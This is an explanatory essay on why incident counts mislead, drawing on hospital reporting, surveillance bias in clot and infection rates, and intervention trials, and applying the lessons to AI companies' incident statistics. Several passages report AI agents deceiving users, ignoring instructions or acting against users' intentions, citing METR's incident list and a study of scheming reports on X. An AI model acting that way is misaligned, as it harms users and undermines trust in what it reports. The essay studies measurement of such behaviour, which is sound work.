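This kind of bias does little harm to learning. If an alert about a faulty pump leads nurses to notice and report twenty more faults, the hospital's reported error rate becomes meaningless, but its engineers have twenty more cases to examine.

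The replacement of the English database shows how much a change of reporting system can alter the count of even the most serious incidents. Between 2021 and 2024, NHS England moved hospitals to a new database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares the average number of reports per month before and after most of the switch.

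| Degree of physical harm | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | up 3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | up 30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | up 89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | up 87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | up 128% |

Total reports rose by 13%, while reports of deaths more than doubled. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Under the old system, hospitals could check the grading before they uploaded a batch, but the new one receives entries live, often from people still learning to use it. The mix of organisations and the definitions of harm also changed. A national safety programme that started in the same months would have appeared to fail badly, and counting only deaths, a seemingly careful choice, would have made it look worse.

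### Do more reports mean a safer hospital?

Because a high count of incident reports does not show danger, many people in the health service concluded that it shows safety, and this idea became policy. NHS Digital's *Patient safety incidents reported (formerly indicators 5a, 5b and 5.4) (NHSOF 5.6)* describes a national indicator whose stated aim is to increase reporting. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* (2019) notes that the Care Quality Commission treats a provider's tendency to report and learn from incidents as a key sign of safety.

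The Department of Health and Social Care's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016) ranked 230 providers using staff survey answers and data from the national database. It rated 18 as outstanding and 102 as good, found significant concerns at 78, and judged that 32 had a poor reporting culture. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, wanted to replace a "quick-fix blame culture" with openness. Peter Walsh, who ran a patient safety charity, welcomed the changes in BBC News' *NHS trusts ranked on learning from mistakes* but worried about the poor quality of the investigations that followed serious incidents. Pascoe and McIntosh (2016), in *Learning from mistakes*, warned that the league would in effect set a target, so that reporting might rise without any increase in learning.

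The evidence for the optimistic reading is mostly circular. Hospitals where staff say that managers encourage reporting get more reports, which shows that encouragement increases reporting or that staff describe their workplace accurately, but not that fewer patients are hurt. The risk-management ratings in the 2009 study may be circular too, if assessors gave hospitals credit for having an active reporting system. A link between higher reporting rates and lower mortality would have been independent evidence, but neither study found one. The 2015 study also found no link between reporting rates and patients' ratings.

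Shojania thinks that a 30% rise in reports is "probably" good news about staff engagement, but that the engagement fades if managers fix nothing. If he is right, reports could rise and later fall at a hospital whose safety never changed. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a recent review of whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up, leaves unresolved how far a rise in reports indicates openness rather than worsening care.

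Low reporting is perhaps more informative than high reporting. A large hospital that files almost no reports in a year is very unlikely to have had almost no incidents, so an inspector has good reason to ask questions. But if one trust files five reports per 100 admissions and another files seven, the inspector has little reason to judge either one safer.

### Does reporting itself make care safer?

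Incident reporting is itself a safety practice, and it takes a lot of staff time. By 2015 the English database of patient safety incidents held more than ten million reports. When Sujan (2018) compared it with the American aviation system in *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, the American system had about 1.25 million, although it dates from 1976. Sujan cites long-running studies, including work by Charles Vincent, that found little evidence that care had become safer. Staff told Sujan that their reports "disappeared into a black hole."

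Reporting may help even if the national trend is flat, since care might have deteriorated without it. It can also help without every report preventing harm. In the first three months of 2009, English organisations filed 250,059 reports. Clinical experts read the 3,698 that described death or severe harm, and the agency followed up 134 incidents with potential for national learning. It issued two national alerts that quarter, one about solutions that patients drink to clear the bowel and the other about surgery for hip fractures. If either alert prevented a few deaths, the system did some good, but nobody could tell that from the total number of reports that quarter.

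Finding out whether an alert worked would require counting the specific harm it was meant to prevent, using death records or patients' notes. More often, reports don't lead to a preventive measure that could be tested this way. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports contained written recommendations for preventing a repeat.

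Reviews of the research tend to concentrate on the earlier steps between reporting an incident and making care safer. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) examines how reporting differs between maternity units, against a background of under-reporting, missing feedback and too little learning. Reporting, feedback and learning are process measures, and a unit could improve on all of them without becoming safer if its investigations kept ending in another reminder to be careful.

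### The SAFE Loop trial

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, tried to redesign incident reporting so that reports lead to action. Nurses on a ward help choose one medication problem, learn to write more informative reports, and report cases of that problem for a few months. Investigators then interview staff, the ward's leaders choose a remedy, and every nurse hears what was decided.

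In a first test on two wards in 2019, reports rose from four a week to ten, and near misses rose from 6% of reports to 47%. In a fuller pilot on another ward, nurses chose to focus on errors at the automated drug-dispensing cabinet. Reports about the cabinet fell from 18 in the six months before the pilot to 8 during the six-month pilot, even though the researchers kept asking for them. Total medication reports fell from 48 to 41.

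The researchers suspect that the second result arose because nurses told the interviewers about problems instead of filing reports. A hospital that judged safety by its reports could take that result as good news. Nurses also explained that interruptions at the cabinet were so frequent that they seemed part of the job. Of the 21 causes the investigation identified, 17 came only from interviews and one came only from a report. The ward put up a "quiet zone" sign and stopped taking non-urgent calls during the morning medication round.

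Whether near misses rose or fell on the pilot ward depends on how they are defined. The 2019 test counted an error as a near miss only if it never reached a patient, while the later pilot also included errors that reached a patient but did no harm. Near misses rose from 79% to 83% of graded reports under the wider definition but fell from 36% to 27% under the narrower one. These percentages come from only 28 graded reports before the pilot and 30 during it, and the researchers ran no significance tests because the pilot was meant to show only that the method was workable.

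The real test of the SAFE Loop is a trial that randomly assigned 20 of the hospital's wards to use it or to continue normal reporting. Seferian and colleagues know of no earlier randomised trial of a method for improving hospital incident reporting. *Conducting a Cluster RCT on Medication Safety in Nursing Units* (Nuckols, Seferian and colleagues, 2021) lists four outcomes: nurses' attitudes, the number of reports, their quality, and the rate of medication events. Only the last measures safety, and it needs a source other than the nurses' reports.

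The SAFE Loop prompts nurses to report a larger share of errors, so a ward could file more reports while making fewer errors. Pharmacists who checked a random sample of doses on every ward, without knowing which wards used the method, would see the drop in errors.

The trial's registry entry, *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, gave July 2025 as the expected completion date. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues published the journal version of the pilot in March 2026. Results from the 20 wards do not seem to have appeared yet, so it is still unknown whether better reporting makes patients safer, even at the hospital that has tested it most carefully.

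### What carries over to AI

The human factors that affect reporting in hospitals should be much the same at AI companies. Employees who expect blame will report less, and those who hear what became of their last report will probably report more. A company that reduces blame and follows up on reports will therefore look worse in its own statistics. A new logging tool can also change an AI company's figures, as the new database changed England's. A public ranking by number of incidents would reward companies for underreporting if low counts were considered good, or for padding their reports if high counts were.

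Exposure is harder to compare across AI companies than across hospitals. Hospitals know how many patients they admit, and an admission means roughly the same thing at one hospital as at another. AI companies seldom publish usage figures that outsiders can compare between companies, and the risk per conversation varies far more between products than the risk per admission does between hospitals.

Outsiders also can't repeat the study by Howell and colleagues for AI. That study needed 148 organisations using the same reporting system, along with deaths, patient ratings and staff surveys from separate sources. Only a handful of companies run the leading AI models. When a chatbot user is harmed after closing the chat, the company may never hear of it, and no national index records expected and actual harms for each product.

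Hospitals and AI developers also face different legal risks. A nurse who reports a wrong dose may fear her manager, but a national body handles negligence claims against English hospitals. An AI developer decides what goes into its own incident file and has to consider that the file could become evidence if a family sues. Confidentiality helped a little in English hospitals and might help AI staff speak up, but it would also keep outsiders from checking the counts.

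An AI company often has the full text of its chatbot's conversations, so it can search them for harmful replies without waiting for a report. Hospitals lack this advantage because nobody records everything that happens on a ward. But the number of harmful replies a company finds depends on how thoroughly it searches.

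## Telling better monitoring from worse safety

American hospitals learned from blood clots how much a recorded rate of harm depends on how hard people look for it. After surgery, a clot can form in a deep vein, break loose and block an artery in the lungs, so hospitals give patients blood thinners or other preventive treatment. By 2013 the rate of such clots was a widely published measure of hospital quality, and payments were soon to depend on it. But many clots cause no symptoms, and a hospital that doesn't scan for them won't record them. This creates surveillance bias, in which those who look harder for harm find more of it and so appear less safe.

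### More scans, more clots

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues looked for this bias in insurance claims for 954,926 patients who had major surgery at 2,786 hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned for clots.

| | Quarter that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
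| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Recorded clots per 100 scans | about 16 | about 8 |

The clot rates already allow for differences in patients' risk. A hospital whose patients develop more clots will also need more scans, but the last row makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the hospitals that scanned heavily just had more patients with swollen legs or chest pain, their scans should have been about as likely to find a clot as scans elsewhere. They were half as likely, which suggests that doctors at these hospitals ordered scans on weaker suspicion.

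The study also scored hospitals on features that usually go with good care, such as accreditations and quality programmes. From the lowest to the highest quarter of hospitals on this score, the rate of recommended preventive treatment rose from 93.3% to 95.5%, and recorded clots rose from 4.8 to 6.4 per 1,000. Such a small improvement in prevention could not have reduced clots by much, but it should not have come with a third more of them. A patient who used the published clot rates to choose a hospital would have tended to choose a worse one.

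MDedge's *VTE rate not an accurate measure of hospital quality* reports that Edwin Livingston, an editor at the journal that published the study, wanted public reporting of hospitals' clot rates reconsidered or cut back. Another of his reasons was that few hospitals treat enough patients for the benefit of prevention to show up in their rates.

Other studies show that many clots go undetected unless doctors look for them. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, the plan for a study in intensive care, cites research on injured patients who had weekly scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans found. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, compares groups of patients by how their hospitals looked for clots. The share of patients with a recorded clot was 5.5% where doctors scanned only on suspicion,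 15.1% where they scanned everyone on day seven, and 20.7% where they scanned everyone twice a week. The last two figures each come from a single group of patients, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. But a hospital that switched from scanning on suspicion to scanning everyone twice a week should expect its recorded clot rate to multiply, even if its patients had no more clots than before.

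Some researchers make this point about their own results. After a hospital began routinely scanning patients with a fracture at the top of the shin bone, it found many more clots than before. The study, *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*, says readers should treat the difference as a comparison of "two diagnostic strategies", not of two levels of risk.

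### A course that doubled the reports

Training staff can raise the number of incidents reported, just as more scanning raises the number of clots found. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* (Jansma, Wagner and colleagues, 2011) compared two similar Dutch hospitals. At one, 44 of about 130 trainee doctors took a safety course, where they practised tracing the causes of incidents and received pocket cards for noting incidents down. The hospital's trainees filed 19 incident reports in the eight months before the course and 44 in the eight months after it began. At the other hospital, which ran no course, trainees' reports fell from 10 to 7 and then to none.

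Most incidents never reached the official reporting system. Course members recorded 165 incidents on their pocket cards, nearly four times as many as all the hospital's trainees reported through that system in eight months. It would probably be wrong, then, to conclude from the official counts that the course more than doubled the danger or that the second hospital was perfectly safe.

The course may not have caused all the extra reports, because the hospital was paying more attention to safety generally, and trainees who had not attended also reported more. According to the questionnaires, those who already filed reports filed more of them, but the course did not lead non-reporters to start.

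### Correcting for how hard people looked

We can correct for surveillance bias if somebody has measured how much monitoring was done. Salm, Schwab and colleagues did this in *Nudge to better care* (2018) for bloodstream infections from central venous catheters in German intensive care units. Doctors confirm such an infection with a blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from a patient's blood, so a unit that takes few cultures will miss infections. The researchers surveyed units on how many cultures they took in 2006 and repeated the survey in 2015.

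In the 90 units that answered both times, the median number of cultures rose from 57.8 to 128.2 per 1,000 patient days. If nothing else had changed, recorded infections should have risen too. Instead, the median infection rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 catheter days. That drop exaggerates the improvement, because a typical unit had only about 2,000 catheter days a year, so a single infection moved its rate by 0.5. A better estimate is the rate ratio, the 2015 infection rate divided by the 2006 rate, pooled across all 639 units that took part in either year.

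| | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Change in infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.83 | 0.68 to 1.02 | down 17%; could be anything from down 32% to up 2% |
| Adjusted for testing and length of stay | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.92 | down 26%; could be anything from down 40% to down 8% |

To adjust the ratio, the researchers used the units' own data to estimate how recorded infections rise with testing and length of stay. Units that took at least 250 cultures per 1,000 patient days recorded 1.5 times as many infections as units that took 50 to 99. Each extra day in the average stay was associated with about 5% more recorded infections. The adjusted ratio compares the two years as if testing and length of stay had not changed. Dividing the unadjusted ratio, 0.83, by the adjusted ratio, 0.74, gives 1.12, so extra testing and longer stays had raised the 2015 rate by about 12% and hidden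 a third of the improvement.

A cruder correction, dividing infections by the number of tests, would greatly overstate the improvement. The number of cultures roughly doubled, so infections per culture fell by more than half, compared with 26% in the adjusted estimate. The clot study has the same problem. The hospitals that scanned most look nearly three times as dangerous per patient as those that scanned least, but twice as safe per scan. Doctors scan the patients most likely to have clots first, so additional scans find fewer clots. The correction has to use the actual relationship between the number of tests and the number of cases found, which is seldom proportional.

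Adjusting for testing can also remove part of a real benefit. Doctors order cultures because they suspect an infection, so a safeguard that prevents infections will also reduce testing, and the adjustment will then treat part of the benefit as a change in detection. This is less of a worry in the German case, because much of the extra testing probably came from a rule that, from 2007, required hospitals to take at least two sets of cultures to be paid for a sepsis case. However, the researchers could not separate cultures taken for catheter infections from the rest. Comparing two points nine years apart also cannot show which practice made the units safer.

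They also left out every infection caused by one common group of bacteria, because the definition for that group had become stricter in 2011.

### AI counts that rose with the searching

The most dramatic AI example is the rise in reports of child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the tipline that US online companies must use to report this material. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

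Amazon filed about 380,000 of the 440,419 AI-related reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2025, and none of its reports concerned AI-made images. When the half-year figures came out, many people took them as a measure of how much abuse material AI was producing. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* attributed the jump from 6,835 reports to "growing misuse of AI to create explicit or fake sexual content". Pfefferkorn, at Stanford, traced the misunderstanding in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* to the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box. Companies ticked it for AI-made images, for users' requests for such images, and for old images that turned up in training data.

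Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and in 2025 it removed and reported 1,098,047 possible matches. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the tipline's director called the volume "really an outlier". The reports came from Amazon's checks of its training data, so a company that trained on the same images without checking them would have filed none.

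| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | over 1.1 million |
| Other companies' finds in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
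| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made abuse material. The full-year figures make that uncertain, because even without Amazon's reports, NCMEC received between 330,000 and 400,000 AI-linked reports, five or six times the 2024 total. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked about 11,000 reported files as AI-made, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The tipline received a million false alarms and companies failed to flag many AI-made files, so we can't use its totals to measure how fast the real problem grew.

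OpenAI's own reports to the tipline rose 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. That is far more than the growth in ChatGPT's users. The number of files in those reports rose only 23-fold, because OpenAI went from about three files per report to one. That change alone more than tripled the number of reports. The remaining growth could reflect more abuse, more ways to upload images or better detection.

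Laws can also inflate a count. In 2024 the US REPORT Act required online companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, the grooming of children for sex. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows trafficking reports up 323% in a year and enticement reports up 158%. NCMEC considers the trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a problem that companies previously did not have to report. Using these reports to measure trafficking before and after the Act would make it look as though the Act had quadrupled trafficking.

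Voluntary disclosure distorts comparisons between companies in the same way. METR, a research group that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents, including 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by this list would put Anthropic last because it describes its failures in detail. METR warns that other incidents, perhaps much worse ones, may be missing because companies didn't report them or didn't catch them.

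Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, made a serious attempt to account for public attention. They collected posts on X in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems deceiving users or ignoring instructions. A language model scored the evidence in each post out of 9, and the researchers merged posts about the same event. This left 698 incidents that scored at least 5, from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same months, posts possibly about such behaviour rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3.

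Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a roughly 2.9-fold rise that growing discussion does not explain. The researchers used one search and one scoring method for the whole period, so they did not look harder towards the end. But users may have started posting better evidence, which the scoring rewards. Many more people may also have been using agents able to delete files or send emails, and the study did not measure that use. The rise is decent evidence that people encountered more of this behaviour, but weak evidence that an AI system became more likely to misbehave on any given task. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the entire study as a single entry in its monitor.

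### Twice as many software flaws

In counts of software flaws, a reassuring percentage can conceal a rise in harm. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools.

A published software flaw is a hazard that usually existed long before anyone found it, and finding it gives the maker a chance to fix it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) therefore cautions that a rise in recorded flaws does not necessarily mean more risk. It adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs and examining software that nobody had checked closely before.

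The harm begins when attackers use a flaw. VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but if the total number of flaws doubles while that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Something like this happened during 2026. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. By mid-November the count had reached 1,363, or about 190 a month since July.

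The share of published flaws known to be exploited was not steady between 2025 and 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, about 1.8% of the flaws published that year. The 1,363 is already about 50% above that total with seven weeks of the year left, and the monthly pace is nearly 80% higher. Garrity shows the share falling from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because the searching added so many flaws to the denominator, though a vendor could present the fall as proof that software security is improving.

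Garrity's most useful figure is the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to the comparable figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). So through June, people were finding many more flaws, but attackers were not quickly exploiting many more of them. The jump since July is more worrying. But a flaw is added to the list only when somebody notices an attack, and in the first half of the year 79 sources were each the first to report an attack. If more people are watching for attacks, part of the jump is also surveillance bias.

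### When a low count pays

Blame, penalties and bonuses distort counts in the opposite direction. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes a scheme that gave each group of company drivers a shared fund of 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle at the start of the year. Each accident cost the group 100 or 200 kronor, depending on its severity, and the drivers spent what was left at the end of the year on a party or a trip. The resulting peer pressure within each group could make people drive more carefully or keep quiet about a scraped bumper, and either would lower the recorded accident rate.

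Recorded injury rates can change even when safety doesn't, because an injury is usually counted only if a worker reports it. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* notes that US law forbids employers to punish employees for reporting an injury, but many workers still struggle to report one. Hu, Ding and Shen (2026), in *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments*, list fear of blame as one reason nurses' recorded injury and near-miss rates are too low.

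*Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* describes a Korean semiconductor company whose clinic was looking after 445 employees with lasting pain, far fewer than a survey of the workforce suggested. The researchers advise investigating departments with too few cases as well as those with too many. Few companies do this, since they are more likely to reward a manager with no recorded injuries than to investigate.

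Penalties can also lower recorded rates by discouraging testing. American hospitals have faced reduced payments for catheter infections, and recorded infections fell by about 50% from 2008 to 2014. Salm and colleagues point out that hospitals also took fewer blood cultures between 2008 and 2010, which would lower the recorded rate without preventing any infections. Two years of reduced testing probably can't explain the whole fall. But recorded infections fell by a similar amount in German units, which faced no financial penalties and tested more, so Salm and colleagues doubt that penalties make sense for an outcome that depends on how often doctors test.

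Legal liability is the main deterrent to AI companies recording and sharing incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, asks why companies have not joined the AI Incident Database in sharing incidents, as he had hoped when he started it. Someone who sues over a defective product has to establish a harm, and courts can order a company to hand over its incident file, which is a written list of harms. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. After that verdict, a company's lawyers would have good reason to discourage engineers from recording harm that their chatbot did to customers.

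McGregor says many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. These can serve engineers nearly as well, but they make the official count meaningless. A company that starts filing 60 of every 100 incidents as bugs will cut its reported incident rate by 60% without hiding anything from its engineers.

He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He also tells those lawyers that AI products are broadly becoming safer and that incident reporting is the best way to demonstrate it. These goals conflict because the more lawyers protect a company by controlling what it records, the less reason outsiders have to believe the resulting incident rate.

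Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised government database, modelled on NASA's for aviation, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Anonymity would probably bring in more reports, but it would also prevent anyone from dividing a company's reports by its usage. The database would therefore be more useful for learning from incidents than for measuring their rates.

### Signs that separate the cases

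An incident count can double because monitoring improved or because safety got worse, and it can halve because reports were suppressed or because safety improved. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to have the number of severe harms, the number of near misses for each harm, and a log of how hard people looked for incidents. The invented figures below describe a company that starts with 90 recorded incidents a quarter and whose usage stays the same.

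| | Before | Better monitoring | Worse safety | Suppression | Better safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 60 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| Minor harms | 27 | 37 | 54 | 22 | 13 |
| Severe harms | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Total recorded | 90 | 180 | 180 | 45 | 45 |
| Near misses per harm | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Conversations reviewed | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Severe harms are useful because they tend to be noticed no matter how hard anyone looks. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, which pools many studies, partly supports this. The share of patients scanned accounted for 69% of the variation between studies in how many lung clots they found. When the researchers counted only clots outside the smallest branches of the lung arteries, it accounted for 14%, which was not statistically significant. That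 is still a correlation of nearly 0.4, and the analysis was too small to rule out a real link, so finding larger clots may also depend partly on scanning.

To help tell better monitoring from worse safety, a severity rating has to measure the harm that occurred rather than the harm that was possible. Monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* show that 2.5 times as many software flaws were made public from January to November 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The number rated critical rose to 3.2 times the earlier figure. But a critical rating describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, and a more thorough search will find critical flaws as well as trivial ones.

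Counts of severe harms should also come from a source other than the reports in question, such as death records or court filings. As the hospital evidence showed, staff often fail to report even the worst harms, and a change of software can inflate the number of reported deaths. Severe harms are also rare, so the drop from 3 to 2 in the table when safety improves could easily be luck.

Near-miss counts depend most on people's willingness to report, because nobody has to explain an injured patient if a near miss goes unrecorded. The Dutch trainees, for example, already rated the importance of reporting harmful incidents at 1.98 out of 2 before the course, which left almost no room for improvement. But when the questionnaire described a wrong patient brought to the operating room and sent back in time, their willingness to report it rose from 0.82 before the course to 1.27 three months after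 it. We should therefore expect better reporting to add mostly near misses, and suppression of reports to remove near misses first.

The ratio of near misses to harms can't by itself distinguish better reporting from better safety when a safeguard intercepts harms. A filter that catches a chatbot's dangerous reply before the user sees it turns a harm into a near miss, so the ratio rises because the product became safer. If near misses rise by about as much as harms fall, the filter is the likelier explanation. If near misses rise while harms stay level, people are probably just reporting more.

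The log of detection effort is the most informative of the three, and companies could easily keep one. It should record how many conversations reviewers read, how they chose them, and which detection software they used and at what sensitivity. It should also record who can file a report, whether lawyers see it first, and whether anyone's bonus depends on the total. With such a log, NCMEC could have seen that Amazon's million reports came from a new scan with a deliberately low threshold. The German researchers could correct their infection rates only because somebody had counted blood cultures in 2006.

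A log does not help much if the safeguard and the new monitoring start on the same day. The German study could compare hundreds of units with different levels of testing to learn how testing affects the count, but a single company has only one series of numbers, and both changes would affect it at the same time. The company should start the monitoring a few months early and switch on the safeguard only after the count has settled at its new level.

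## Choosing a comparison and counting enough events

Even if a company's monitoring stabilises before its safeguard starts, something else can cause a later fall in recorded incidents. Harm may be falling everywhere, with or without the safeguard, which researchers call a secular trend. Two hospital programmes used similar methods and ended with almost the same infection rate, but only the second programme's design could reveal such a trend.

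### Michigan and England

In 2004, as part of the Keystone project, intensive care units in Michigan began a campaign against bloodstream infections from central venous catheters. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes what staff had to do: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the femoral vein in the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Staff followed a checklist, and colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days to 1.4.

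That is a fall of 82%, but the estimate from the study's statistical model was 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 77%. A few units with very high rates had raised the starting average, but the median was only 2.7. The study also lacked baseline figures for 48 of the 103 units, mostly because they started the programme straight away. The missing data don't seem to explain the improvement, because infections fell by 85% in the 53 units that reported continuously from the start.

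The study had no comparison group of units without the programme. Pronovost and colleagues could not assign units at random because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date.

Matching Michigan, the programme whose units counted infections inconsistently, was an attempt to repeat the result in England between 2009 and 2011. In adult units, the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, a 60% drop that brought England's rate almost level with Michigan's. Anyone comparing only the rates before and after would have concluded that the programme worked.

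But the English units joined in four groups at different times, and each group began by reporting its infections for a few months before it trained in the precautions. The invented rates below show why this matters. Each group reports for one quarter before training, and a dash marks a quarter before the group began reporting.

| Group | Rate in four successive quarters if the programme causes the fall | Rate if everyone is improving anyway |
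|---|---|---|
| Trains in the second quarter | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 2.5, 2 |
| Trains in the third quarter | –, 4, 2, 2 | –, 3, 2.5, 2 |
| Trains in the fourth quarter | –, –, 4, 2 | –, –, 2.5, 2 |

Every group's rate falls to 2 in both columns. But a group that joins late should start at the old rate of 4 if the programme is responsible, or at about the rate earlier groups have already reached if everyone is improving anyway.

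The English figures looked like the right-hand column. Each new group joined with a rate close to what the previous group had reached after training, and no group improved faster after training than before. The programme did not target infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care, but these fell just as quickly as the ones it did target.

This doesn't prove that the programme achieved nothing. Waiting units could read its advice on a public website from the first day, and some may have tried harder because their turn was coming. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) gives another reason for caution. The government had promoted nearly all the same precautions since 2007, and two units outside the programme were using them too. In the 17 participating units that the researchers visited, staff in one credited the programme with transforming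 their care and staff in five said it had strengthened existing efforts, but it had made little difference in the other 11.

Matching Michigan therefore mostly compared units that took the precautions with others that also took them. The same could easily happen in AI. If a company adopts a self-harm filter and we compare it with rivals that already have one, the filter will seem useless even if it works well.

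Kaveh Shojania, the critic of hospital incident statistics, and Vineet Chopra suspected that the infections had fallen less than the recorded rate had. In their editorial *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, they point out that doctors who believe they have prevented infections will suspect fewer of them and order fewer blood cultures, which could lower the recorded rate in every unit at once. Some of the fall was probably real, because a separate national count of bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, had halved since 2008. But that count also depends on blood cultures, so it isn't conclusive.

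### The trial that supported Keystone

A randomised trial gave the Michigan approach better support. It divided 35 American hospitals, with 45 intensive care units, into two groups. One started the programme in March 2007 and the other in October.

| Infections per 1,000 catheter days | Started in March | Started in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.48 | 2.71 |
| October to December 2007 | 1.33 | 2.16 |
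| Change | down 70% | down 20% |

After statistical adjustment, the rate was 81% lower in the group that started first, with a wide confidence interval of 43% to 94%. Simpler calculations give smaller effects. Comparing how much the rate fell in each group gives a reduction of 63%, and comparing only the final rates gives 38%. With so few hospitals, the first group started with a higher rate by chance, and that rate would probably have fallen somewhat without the programme. But the second group had already begun the programme in the final quarter, which would make the difference between the groups look too small.

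All of these figures favour the programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude from this trial and a study of deaths that Keystone's effects were probably real. In the second study, in-hospital mortality fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the region, but the difference in deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant.

### Subtracting the trend

Suppose some AI companies adopt a safeguard, and their incidents fall from 8.0 to 4.0 per million conversations. Over the same period, incidents at similar companies without the safeguard fall from 7.0 to 4.2. The first group will want to announce a 50% reduction. But the others managed 40% without the safeguard, so its effect is:

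(4.0 ÷ 8.0) ÷ (4.2 ÷ 7.0) = 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83

The safeguard reduced incidents by 17%. Without it, the first group's expected rate would have been 4.8, which is 60% of 8.0. Its actual rate was 4.0.

Researchers call this a difference-in-differences comparison. They often subtract instead of dividing, which changes the answer. The rate at the other companies fell by 2.8, so the first group's expected rate without the safeguard is 5.2, and the estimated reduction from the safeguard is 23%. Neither method is always right, so the researchers should choose one before they see the results. Division usually suits incident counts better because the count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that gets recorded. If journalists lose interest in chatbots and record a third fewer incidents at every company, that change cancels out. The effect of a new reporting form doesn't cancel out if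 only the companies with the safeguard introduced it.

Both methods assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the safeguard. That is often doubtful, because the companies that adopt safeguards first tend to already take safety seriously. Several years of earlier figures help to check the assumption. If the adopters' incident rates were already falling by 50% a year while the others' fell by 40%, the 17% is a continuation of the old difference.

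### Bad years and new models

Companies and governments often act after an unusually bad year. Because of regression to the mean, the next year is usually better.

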